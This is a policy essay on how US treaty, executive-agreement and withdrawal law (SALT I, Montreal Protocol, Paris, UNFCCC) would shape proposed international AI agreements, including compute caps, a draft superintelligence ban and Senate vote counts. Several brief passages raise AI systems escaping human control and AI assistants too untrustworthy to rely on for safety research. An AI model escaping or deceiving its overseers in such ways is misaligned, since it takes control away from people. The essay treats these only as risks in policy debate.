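Presidents have less freedom over weapons. As first passed in 1961, the Arms Control and Disarmament Act required a treaty or further legislation before any action under any law could oblige the country to reduce or limit its armed forces or armaments. The current version, in the U.S. Code section titled *Policy formulation*, applies only to limits that are "militarily significant". To meet its terms, a president needs either the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a law passed by both houses.

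In May 1972, Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. Nixon sent the ABM Treaty, which set permanent limits on missile defences, to the Senate. He sent the SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, to both houses of Congress for approval by joint resolution.

Nixon still faced pressure from Senate hawks when he sought approval from both houses instead of submitting SALT I as a treaty. Henry Jackson, a Democrat who had supported the 1963 test ban, attached an amendment asking that no future treaty leave American intercontinental forces smaller than the Soviet Union's. The Senate then passed the resolution by 88 to 2, so the agreement would easily have succeeded as a treaty. SALT I therefore shows that a president can use the two-house route for arms control, but not that the route can work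 for an agreement that lacks 67 Senate votes.

The act has gaps that a president could use. The provision does not define "militarily significant". It covers action taken "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act", so a president could claim to be acting under the Constitution instead. It also applies only to steps that "obligate" the country, which leaves out voluntary restraint. In September 1991, for example, George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised similar steps a week later. Neither leader needed a treaty to do this, and both could have reversed course without violating one.

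Congress can also impose stricter rules for a particular agreement. In 1994 it required presidents to submit changes to the ABM Treaty for the Senate's consent. The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run*, which opposed the Clinton administration's plan, said the administration intended in 1996 to make some changes without that consent. Clinton later agreed to submit them. Helms was waiting for these changes when he refused to hold hearings on the CTBT.

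### Tightening the Montreal Protocol without a new vote

A treaty can also let its members add to their obligations after the Senate has consented. The Montreal Protocol has two procedures for this. An *amendment*, such as the Kigali Amendment, can bring in new chemicals and binds only the countries that ratify it, so the Senate votes again. An *adjustment* changes the timetable for a chemical that the Protocol already controls. The parties try to agree unanimously. If they cannot, two-thirds of those voting can adopt an adjustment, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every member six months after formal notice, without further ratification.

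In 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to move the end of CFC production in developed countries from 2000 to 1996. The EPA wrote the earlier date into its rules without a vote in either house of Congress. It could do so because the ozone section of the Clean Air Act, which Congress rewrote in 1990, defines the Protocol to include later adjustments and requires the EPA to speed up its own timetable when the Protocol's becomes stricter.

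In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court limited the domestic effect of other decisions by the treaty parties. The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that developed countries had to phase out by 2005 except for uses the parties agreed were critical. The parties had approved an exemption for the United States but said that users should draw on existing stocks before anyone produced more. The Natural Resources Defense Council argued that the EPA had violated this decision by allowing too much new production.

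The court ruled that the parties' decision was a political commitment between governments that American judges could not enforce. The judges reasoned that if such decisions automatically became federal law, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, which would raise serious constitutional problems. The case concerned a decision about exemptions, and the court did not strike down adjustments. Still, its reasoning suggests that an adjustment changes what American companies must do mainly because Congress provided for it in the Clean Air Act.

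### Paris: in, out, in and out

A president could join the Paris Agreement without the Senate partly because it does not legally require countries to meet their emissions targets. Each country must report its emissions and submit a plan of its own design for limiting them, which it is expected to make more ambitious every five years. In the final hours of the negotiations, American officials insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about developed countries' targets, because a binding duty would have strengthened the case that the agreement needed the Senate's consent.

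The Foreign Relations Committee said in 1992 that any later decision to adopt "targets and timetables" would need the Senate's consent. The Obama administration could answer that the Paris Agreement imposed no binding targets, and that the president could carry out its procedural duties under the 1992 UN climate convention and existing law. A critic could reply that the agreement was built around targets, whether or not they were binding. *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) classifies Paris as a sole executive agreement. That label may understate the role of the convention, which the Senate had approved and Paris was meant to carry forward.

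Four presidential decisions followed:

| President | Decision | Formal notice to the UN | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Join | 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Trump | Leave | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Biden | Rejoin | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Trump | Leave | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

The Paris Agreement's own rules delayed the first US exit more than American law did. Under the rules set out in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a country must be a member for three years before it can give notice, and must then wait another year to leave. Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but it took effect only on the day after the 2020 election, which he lost. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the country was out for 107 days. By 2025 the three years had passed again, so the second exit took only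 one year.

The three-year rule restarts each time a country joins. If a president rejoined in the spring of 2029, the United States could not give notice of withdrawal before the spring of 2032 or leave before the spring of 2033. It would therefore be bound for at least four years, the length of a presidential term, which is longer than any guarantee Obama got from Congress.

### Leaving a treaty the Senate approved

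The Constitution sets out how the United States makes a treaty but not how it leaves one. In 1979 President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan as part of establishing relations with China. Senator Barry Goldwater, who had opposed the 1963 test ban, sued him with other members of Congress. An appeals court ruled that Carter had the authority to end the treaty, but in *Goldwater v. Carter* the Supreme Court dismissed the case without a majority opinion. Four justices thought it was a political question that the courts should not answer. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought the case was premature because Congress as a whole had not yet confronted the president.

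Presidents have since relied on that silence to leave treaties on their own. When George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty, 32 members of the House sued, and a district court dismissed their case too. The usual legal view today, set out in the American Law Institute's 2018 summary of foreign relations law, is that a president may leave a treaty if its terms allow it and neither the Senate's resolution nor a statute forbids it. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, disagrees. Under his "mirror image rule", which no court has adopted, a president who needed the approval of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate to enter an agreement would need similar approval to leave it.

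A president may be able to leave a treaty even when a statute restricts withdrawal. In 2019 Congress required four months' warning before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly over each other's territory to observe military forces. The Justice Department advised that this requirement interfered with the president's exclusive power over diplomacy, and Trump gave notice of withdrawal in 2020 without waiting the four months. In December 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving the North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of the NATO alliance, without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but a president could make the same argument against that law.

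On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing the country's withdrawal from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the 1992 climate convention, according to the World Resources Institute's *The United States Withdraws from the UNFCCC* (2026). The memorandum did not itself end American membership of the convention, which requires written notice and then a year's wait before withdrawal takes effect. Sue Biniaz, a former climate negotiator, and Jean Galbraith, a law professor, point out in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal* that the memorandum described withdrawal from United Nations bodies as ceasing to take part in them or fund them.

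The United States gave formal notice on 27 February, and its exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). It was therefore still a member in early December 2026, though it sent no delegation to the November climate summit in Turkey.

A lawsuit challenging Trump's withdrawal from the climate convention would probably fail. Schonhardt (2026), in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, asked several law professors about who might be able to sue. A state or an environmental group would have to show that the withdrawal caused it a specific injury. That would be hard because the convention does not require the United States to cut its emissions by any particular amount, a vagueness that also made it easy to approve in 1992. Members of Congress could argue that Trump had nullified the Senate's vote, but Curtis Bradley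 of the University of Chicago expects judges either to call the question political or to side with the president.

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, according to *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026). The new Congress meets almost two months before the U.S. exit from the climate convention takes effect and could pass a law to block it. Trump could veto that law, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, whereas approving the convention took two-thirds of the Senate alone.

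### Could a later president rejoin on the 1992 vote?

The answer also matters for the Paris Agreement, because only members of the convention can join it. International law would make a return easy. A new president could deposit the papers for the convention, rejoin it 90 days later, then deposit a second set for Paris and rejoin that after another 30 days. Nevitt and Patel calculate that the United States could be back in both within 120 days of a new president taking office in 2029.

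It is unclear whether American law lets a president rejoin without a new Senate vote. Biniaz and Galbraith argue that the Senate's 1992 resolution consenting to the treaty still authorizes a president to join. Nothing in the resolution limits the United States to joining once, and the Senate could repeal it but has not. Presidents already decide when to ratify a treaty after the Senate consents, sometimes years later and under a new administration. On this view, rejoining is another use of the same permission.

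The opposing view is that the president used up the Senate's consent by ratifying the convention in October 1992. On this view, the Senate approved a single act of joining, which a withdrawal undoes. Otherwise, a single two-thirds vote would let every later president leave and rejoin a treaty at will, even after most senators had turned against it. Michael Gerrard of Columbia University told Schonhardt that no court has decided whether a withdrawal cancels earlier consent.

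The wording of the resolution favours Biniaz and Galbraith, as does the courts' tendency to stay out of these disputes. If judges will not stop a president from leaving the convention, they are unlikely to stop a later one from rejoining. To avoid the argument, a president could ask the Senate for a new vote or ask both houses to approve membership by law. Relying on the old resolution would also bring back its terms. Senators could insist that the committee's 1992 understanding about "targets and timetables" still applied, so rejoining this way would not make it any easier to accept binding limits.

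### Does the Senate's consent make a commitment last?

The United States will have been a member of the UN climate convention for almost 33 years when it leaves. It was in the Paris Agreement for about four years and then, after rejoining, for about five. Trump withdrew from the Paris Agreement in his first term but stayed in the convention. The ABM Treaty, which also had Senate consent, lasted 30 years.

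These cases do not prove that the Senate's vote kept presidents from leaving. Treaties that win two-thirds usually have support in both parties, and that support could protect them whatever their legal form. The convention also required very little. In a study Hathaway cites, the political scientist Lisa Martin argues that treaties signal a stronger intention to comply than executive agreements do. But her study puts agreements that presidents make alone in the same category as those that both houses approve, so it cannot show whether a two-thirds Senate vote signals more than approval by both houses.

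Membership also does not guarantee that a president will comply with a treaty. In 2025, before announcing the withdrawal, the administration failed to submit a report on American emissions that the convention required, and no senator had a practical way to make it do so.

Domestic statutes are harder for a president to escape. If a president left the Montreal Protocol, the Clean Air Act would still ban the production of CFCs, and the 2020 law on HFCs would still require their reduction. Congress would have to repeal those laws, and companies that had invested in substitutes would have reason to object. A statute gives less protection if it leaves the main decisions to an agency. In early 2026, without a change to the Clean Air Act, the administration repealed the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare, on which federal climate rules had depended.

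## What agreements on AI are proposed, and where do American politicians stand?

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they had not agreed to limit what their companies build. Researchers have drafted treaties that would go much further, up to a worldwide ban on training the largest models. In September, 17 senators asked President Trump for a formal agreement with China on standards for advanced AI, which would go further than the existing agreements but not as far as a ban.

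### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026. Their governments then planned talks for September, the two countries' first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The channel does not restrict what anyone may build, and its value will depend on which incidents each government reports and how quickly.

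The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump and Xi adopted "super intelligence" as their term for AI in general, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for future systems far more capable than people.

On 20 November, after the summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that someone supervises a system that picks its own targets. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed on a narrower point, that humans should control the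 decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents can make political commitments like these, and their successors can drop them, without the Senate's approval.

### Shared principles and a signed convention

Britain wants a wider agreement on principles. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Governments have yet to negotiate the text, which would determine how much the compact binds the United States.

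The United States has already signed one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. The Biden administration signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The convention requires governments to keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but each country can choose how to address the risks from private companies. The convention does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

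Signing did not make the United States a member. In August 2026 the convention was not on the Senate's list of treaties received since January 2025. Even if the United States ratified it, the convention would not limit how powerful a model a company could train. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists it among recent government efforts that many researchers consider insufficient, because so many of those efforts rely on broad principles or voluntary promises.

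### Where treaty proposals draw the line

Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would regulate models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a chip. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable. Governments can track computation more easily than ideas because large training runs need specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain.

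Proposals differ widely on how much computation a training run can use before controls apply. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10²⁵, 10,000 times as much. Some drafts set several thresholds. Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Thresholds in law have mostly been higher. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models from 10²⁵ FLOP, and Biden's 2023 executive order required American companies to report training runs above 10²⁶.

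Any fixed limit on computation goes out of date, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less of it. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review the limit at least once a year, and other researchers suggest every couple of months. A treaty with such a limit would therefore need a way to change it without negotiating a new treaty, as the Montreal Protocol has for its timetables.

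Researchers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to show that a model is safe. Righetti expects that governments will need persuasive evidence that a model is dangerous before they intervene, for example from a trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Nobody yet knows how to test a model for every dangerous ability, so tests may be inconclusive. In that case, Miotti and Wasil's rule would stop the project, while Righetti's approach would probably let it continue.

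Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would regulate AI development without banning it outright. Auditors would examine any model above a computation threshold, along with the developer's security and how the company is run. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test models, could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. American companies could keep building larger models, but the network could stop them, and the United States would not fully control it.

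### A draft treaty to halt frontier training

The most detailed proposal would stop development at the frontier, meaning work on the most capable models. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published a full draft text that November. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. These are the draft's main terms:

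- *Parties.* The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, and each would have a veto.
- *Training.* Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. For models that already exist, further training could not exceed 10²³.
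- *Chips.* Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
- *Research.* Members would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would punish people who carried it out.
- *Verification.* Governments would track chips, gather intelligence, interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers. They could also request inspections of suspicious sites, up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours.
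- *Enforcement.* If sanctions and other pressure failed, a member could sabotage, seize or attack the facilities of any country, inside or outside the agreement, that was trying to build superintelligence.
- *Exit.* The agreement would have no end date. A member could leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

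The ban would apply even to models well behind the frontier. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. The technical body that runs the agreement could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China objected.

The limits on chips help enforce the limits on training. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second by the draft's measure. At half that speed, 16 H100s would need about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore do a small training run in secret, but would need years to break the main ban.

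Four years is long enough for better methods to weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after four years, a run at the 10²⁴ limit would produce a model that would have taken about 80 times as much computation at the start. They therefore propose restricting research as well as chips, though they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

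Research is also much harder to monitor than large data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But they concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on an entirely different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

The draft's inspection terms are weaker than they look because every inspection of a suspicious site would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council. China could therefore refuse an inspection in China, and the United States could refuse one at home. Although the draft bases this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, that treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. To check on each other, the two countries would have to rely on routine monitoring, whistleblowers and their own intelligence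 agencies.

The council could also amend the agreement by consensus, and the draft does not require national legislatures to approve the change. In urgent cases the head of the technical body could change the training limits for 30 days without asking the council first.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that they cite, a large minority (38 per cent) put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

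A less drastic plan would be to pause briefly and use AI to work out how to keep more advanced systems under control. Scher and colleagues regard this as a gamble, because the systems doing the work might not be trustworthy or capable enough to solve the problem. Critics worry that monitoring chips and researchers would give governments dangerous powers. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence could concentrate far more power in a handful of people.

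The draft agreement depends on governments acting early. It would control training but leave people mostly free to run existing models. Scher and colleagues say this would no longer be enough once AI could do a large part of AI research, because governments would then also have to control how people use models. AI has moved closer to that point since they wrote.

### How would the limits end?

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Finke starts from a similar cap on training computation and asks when governments should relax it. Finke examined the exit terms of earlier agreements, including START I, the ABM Treaty, the Paris Agreement and the Montreal Protocol. These terms mainly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave, and none of them specifies conditions under which the whole agreement would end because it had achieved its purpose.

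Each obvious way to decide when to relax the limits has a weakness. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it has little to do with whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race. A run of years without serious AI accidents would be little evidence that more powerful models are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate guide, but experts do not agree on how much progress would be enough.

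Finke therefore recommends postponing that decision. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to deal with AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The two proposals lead to quite different commitments:

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Expected members | Led by the United States and China, open to others | NATO countries and China |
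| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| If members cannot agree on relaxing the limits | The limits stay | The agreement ends unless members agree to extend it |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 4 months |

In Scher and colleagues' draft, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to relax them. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted the limits to lapse could wait five years and then refuse both the new conditions and an extension. A senator who dislikes permanent commitments, as many opponents of the CTBT did in 1999, would have less to object to in Finke's plan, but it would also give less protection if safety research went slowly.

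Finke chose four months' notice for withdrawal because the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, so members would have time to leave and stay ahead if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. If no outside country could build frontier AI, Finke would not allow withdrawal.

### What senators have asked for

On 23 September 2026, just before Xi's visit, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators wrote to Trump. They called for a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They argued that recent safety incidents had shown that unregulated testing and release endangered national and international infrastructure.

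The senators wanted the talks to cover standards for developing and testing models, monitoring of those models, human control of autonomous systems, and technical means of verifying any agreement between the two countries. The September summit produced an incident channel and further talks, which met their request for dialogue but not for verified standards.

Many in Congress also want to deny China the chips it needs to compete. In early December, Congress was considering stricter controls on AI chip exports in its annual defence bill, The Washington Sun reported. A senator can consistently support both tighter controls and an agreement, since controls might give American negotiators something to trade. But the two policies could eventually conflict, because the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict chip exports only to countries outside it, and China would be a founding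 member.

Republican senators have disagreed about domestic AI rules. In September 2025 Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers of the most advanced AI take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release. The same month Ted Cruz of Texas, the Commerce Committee's chairman, proposed letting AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations. In July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. These positions on domestic law are only a rough guide to how Republicans would vote on a treaty with China.

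### The president, the companies and the public

Trump became somewhat more open to safeguards in autumn 2026, but not to strict rules. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. At the Washington summit later that month, Xi, rather than Trump, stressed that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Reuters reported in early November that Trump did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen summit, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. That position is compatible with an incident channel but not with a treaty that caps training.

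The heads of several leading AI companies have described the technology as extremely dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has indicated that he joined the race to build AI because he thought it would go ahead without him.

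These warnings do not amount to support for a treaty. According to Finke, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would prefer slower development, but they doubted that an international agreement was feasible. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. A company that delays alone risks falling behind its competitors, and an agreement would remove that risk only if it also bound those competitors.

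Finke thinks public support for limiting AI development is plausible in the United States and Britain, based on polls from 2023 and 2025. But people who support limits in general might not accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres, which Scher and colleagues' draft would require.

### The Senate elected in November 2026

Democrats won control of the Senate in the November elections. They gained nine seats, in Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, Maine, Mississippi, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026, *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska*). The Associated Press called Alaska last, on 17 November.

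The new Senate will have 56 members in the Democratic caucus and 44 Republicans. Two of the 56 are not Democrats but sit with them (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). If all 56 supported a treaty on AI, it would still need 11 Republican votes with all 100 senators voting. Until his term ends in January 2029, Trump will decide whether to negotiate such a treaty and whether to send it to the Senate.

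## Which veto points would an AI agreement meet, and what do the earlier votes suggest?

An AI incident channel with China needs no vote in Congress. Common rules for testing AI models would need an act of Congress before they could bind American companies. A verified limit on training would also need an act of Congress, and probably the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Even if every member of the Democratic caucus voted in favour, ending a filibuster in the Senate that meets in January 2027 would take at least four Republican votes, and approving a treaty would take at least 11. President Trump could stop any of these agreements before senators saw a text.

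### Three agreements and their routes

| | Incident channel | Common testing and reporting rules | Verified limit on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible legal form | Non-binding commitment or sole executive agreement | Non-binding standards backed by a statute, or a congressional-executive agreement | Article II treaty or congressional-executive agreement |
| Who must act | The president and federal agencies | The president, both houses of Congress and a testing agency | The president, both houses, the security agencies and an inspection agency |
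| Senate votes needed | None | 60 to end a filibuster, then a majority | 67 for a treaty and 60 for the law that carries it out, or 60 for one law that does both |
| Republicans needed if all 56 in the Democratic caucus agree | None | 4 | 11 for a treaty, 4 for a law |
| Where it could stop | The White House, Beijing, or companies that do not report | Negotiation, committee, filibuster, the House, a veto, the courts | All of these, plus 34 senators, a refused inspection or a cut in funding |

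The White House and the Chinese State Council announced the incident channel in nearly identical sentences (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House referred to "SI incidents" and the State Council to "AI incidents", and neither sentence defines an incident. Trump needed no vote because the channel restricts nobody. It will work only while both sides use it. New START had a joint commission for settling disputes, but by January 2023, when the State Department complained to Congress, Russia had not met the United States there since October 2021 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Private companies run most frontier models, so the United States may have little to share through the channel unless a law requires companies to report incidents.

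Testing and reporting rules need that law. In September 2026 Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill. The Senate blocked the request, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection is enough to block this shortcut. If the bill has not passed by early January, it will expire with the current Congress, and Kennedy would have to start again.

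The ordinary route will probably still take 60 votes. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to change how the filibuster works, challenged Chuck Schumer for the Democratic leadership and lost (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*).

A limit on AI training would, in principle, be easier to adopt through one law that both approves the agreement and carries it out, because a treaty would need the votes of 67 senators and then a law to carry it out. But the Senate has insisted on treaties for most arms control, and many senators would see a limit agreed with China as arms control. Whether the Arms Control and Disarmament Act would apply is less clear, because the act covers limits on "armaments" and a commercial AI model may not be one. A president would find it harder to argue that the act does not apply if the limit also bound the Defense Department.

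Scher and colleagues also describe how governments could reach the full agreement in stages. Early stages could use the simpler legal forms and give each side some evidence of how the other behaves. The stage that bans large training runs would still need Congress.

### Counting to 67

A treaty would need votes from 11 of the 44 Republicans. If every Democrat favours the treaty more than any Republican does, the pivotal senator is the eleventh most favourable Republican. Only 34 votes are needed to block the treaty, so Republicans could do so alone even if ten of them voted for it.

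Earlier votes give a rough idea of whether winning a quarter of Republicans is realistic. For each of four agreements, the table shows how many votes there would be if the same share of 44 Republicans voted yes (rounded down), along with all 56 members of the Democratic caucus.

| Earlier vote | Republicans in favour | Same share of 44 | Total votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | 4 of 54 | 3 | 59 | −8 |
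| New START, 2010 | About a third | 14 | 70 | +3 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 21 of 48 | 19 | 75 | +8 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | At least 29 of 55 | 23 | 79 | +12 |

Three of the four would pass. These votes all took place under Democratic presidents, and Republicans might trust an agreement with China more if Trump had signed it, as Kreps and colleagues' model predicts. Trump may be the president best placed to win over 11 Republicans, but he opposes strict rules, so he is unlikely to ask them to vote for any.

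Assuming that all 56 would vote yes is also optimistic. Some might think Trump's terms too weak, or not want to hand him a success. Republicans held nine of the 56 seats until November, including seats in Texas and Mississippi, and the senators who won them may be cautious. If all nine voted no, the treaty would need votes from 20 Republicans, or 45 per cent of the party's senators, slightly more than the share that supported the Kigali Amendment.

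The House is less of an obstacle for the next two years. Democrats will hold at least 259 of its 435 seats, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026), so they could pass a bill there without Republican votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which means 11 Republicans in the Senate again and about 31 in the House.

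### A law to bind companies and admit inspectors

An agreement between presidents would not by itself stop an American company from training a model. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize private steel mills without authority from Congress, and a company facing a training ban would probably cite that case. Existing statutes give a president little authority for such a ban. President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry's role in national defence, that made companies report very large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Export controls cover chips and technology that leave the country. Congress did not write the Defense Production Act or the export control law to stop a company from training a model at home.

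Congress could pass a ban before any treaty exists. On 23 September 2026, Bernie Sanders of Vermont and other lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill has little chance while Trump can veto it. But even a much weaker law of this kind could change a later vote on a treaty, as the Clean Air Act did in 1988.

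The best model for the inspection part is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which Congress passed in October 1998, 18 months after the Senate consented to the convention. The act makes the convention's bans enforceable against private people and companies and protects confidential business information. International inspectors can enter a chemical plant with the owner's consent or, if the owner refuses, with a warrant. The president can deny an inspection that may threaten national security.

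An AI law could copy most of this, but it would also need to define a training run, make the owners of large chip clusters declare them, and provide for changes in the limit. Without that last provision, American judges might treat a new limit as a promise between governments that courts cannot enforce, as an appeals court treated a decision under the Montreal Protocol in 2006.

Foreign inspectors have worked at private American sites before. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in Utah owned by the company Hercules. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency for that treaty in 1988. As Wasil and colleagues describe, the agency trained American inspectors and escorted the foreign ones. Under START I, inspectors stayed at certain plants around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile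 or another item the treaty limited.

Data centres are harder to inspect than the gates of a missile plant because an inspector has to know what the chips are computing, and a single centre may serve thousands of customers who expect privacy. Scher and colleagues want chips to have tamper-resistant devices that report how the chips are used, and they expect inspectors to need continuous physical access until such devices exist.

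An AI agreement would need funding every year. *The Blue Wave* (Ortiz, 2026) names two bills on foreign and military policy that Congress must pass annually: the defence authorisation act and the act that funds the State Department and foreign operations. Supporters could use the defence bill to set up an inspection agency, but the agency's money would have to come from an appropriations act. Opponents can use spending bills to block an agreement, as Congress did in the late 1990s to stop the EPA from carrying out the Kyoto Protocol.

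### What would the security agencies want?

In 1963 the Joint Chiefs accepted a test ban in return for four safeguards, and their support helped bring in Republican votes. Defence and intelligence agencies could ask for similar safeguards in an AI treaty. These might be a well-funded military AI programme within the treaty's limits, laboratories that keep their best researchers, chips held ready for a return to large training runs, and better intelligence on foreign projects. The agencies have valuable AI capabilities to protect. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that AI already strengthens American cyber defences and is advancing autonomous military systems.

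Critics of the 1963 bargain complained that the permitted tests mattered more than the banned ones. The same complaint would be much more serious against an AI treaty that exempted government training. Underground tests kept the arms race going, but the treaty still reduced fallout because those tests spread far less of it. A limit on AI training has no such separate benefit. If very capable models are dangerous because people may lose control of them, a model that the Defense Department trains is as dangerous as a company's. China would claim the same exemption, and inspectors could not tell an exempt site from an illegal one.

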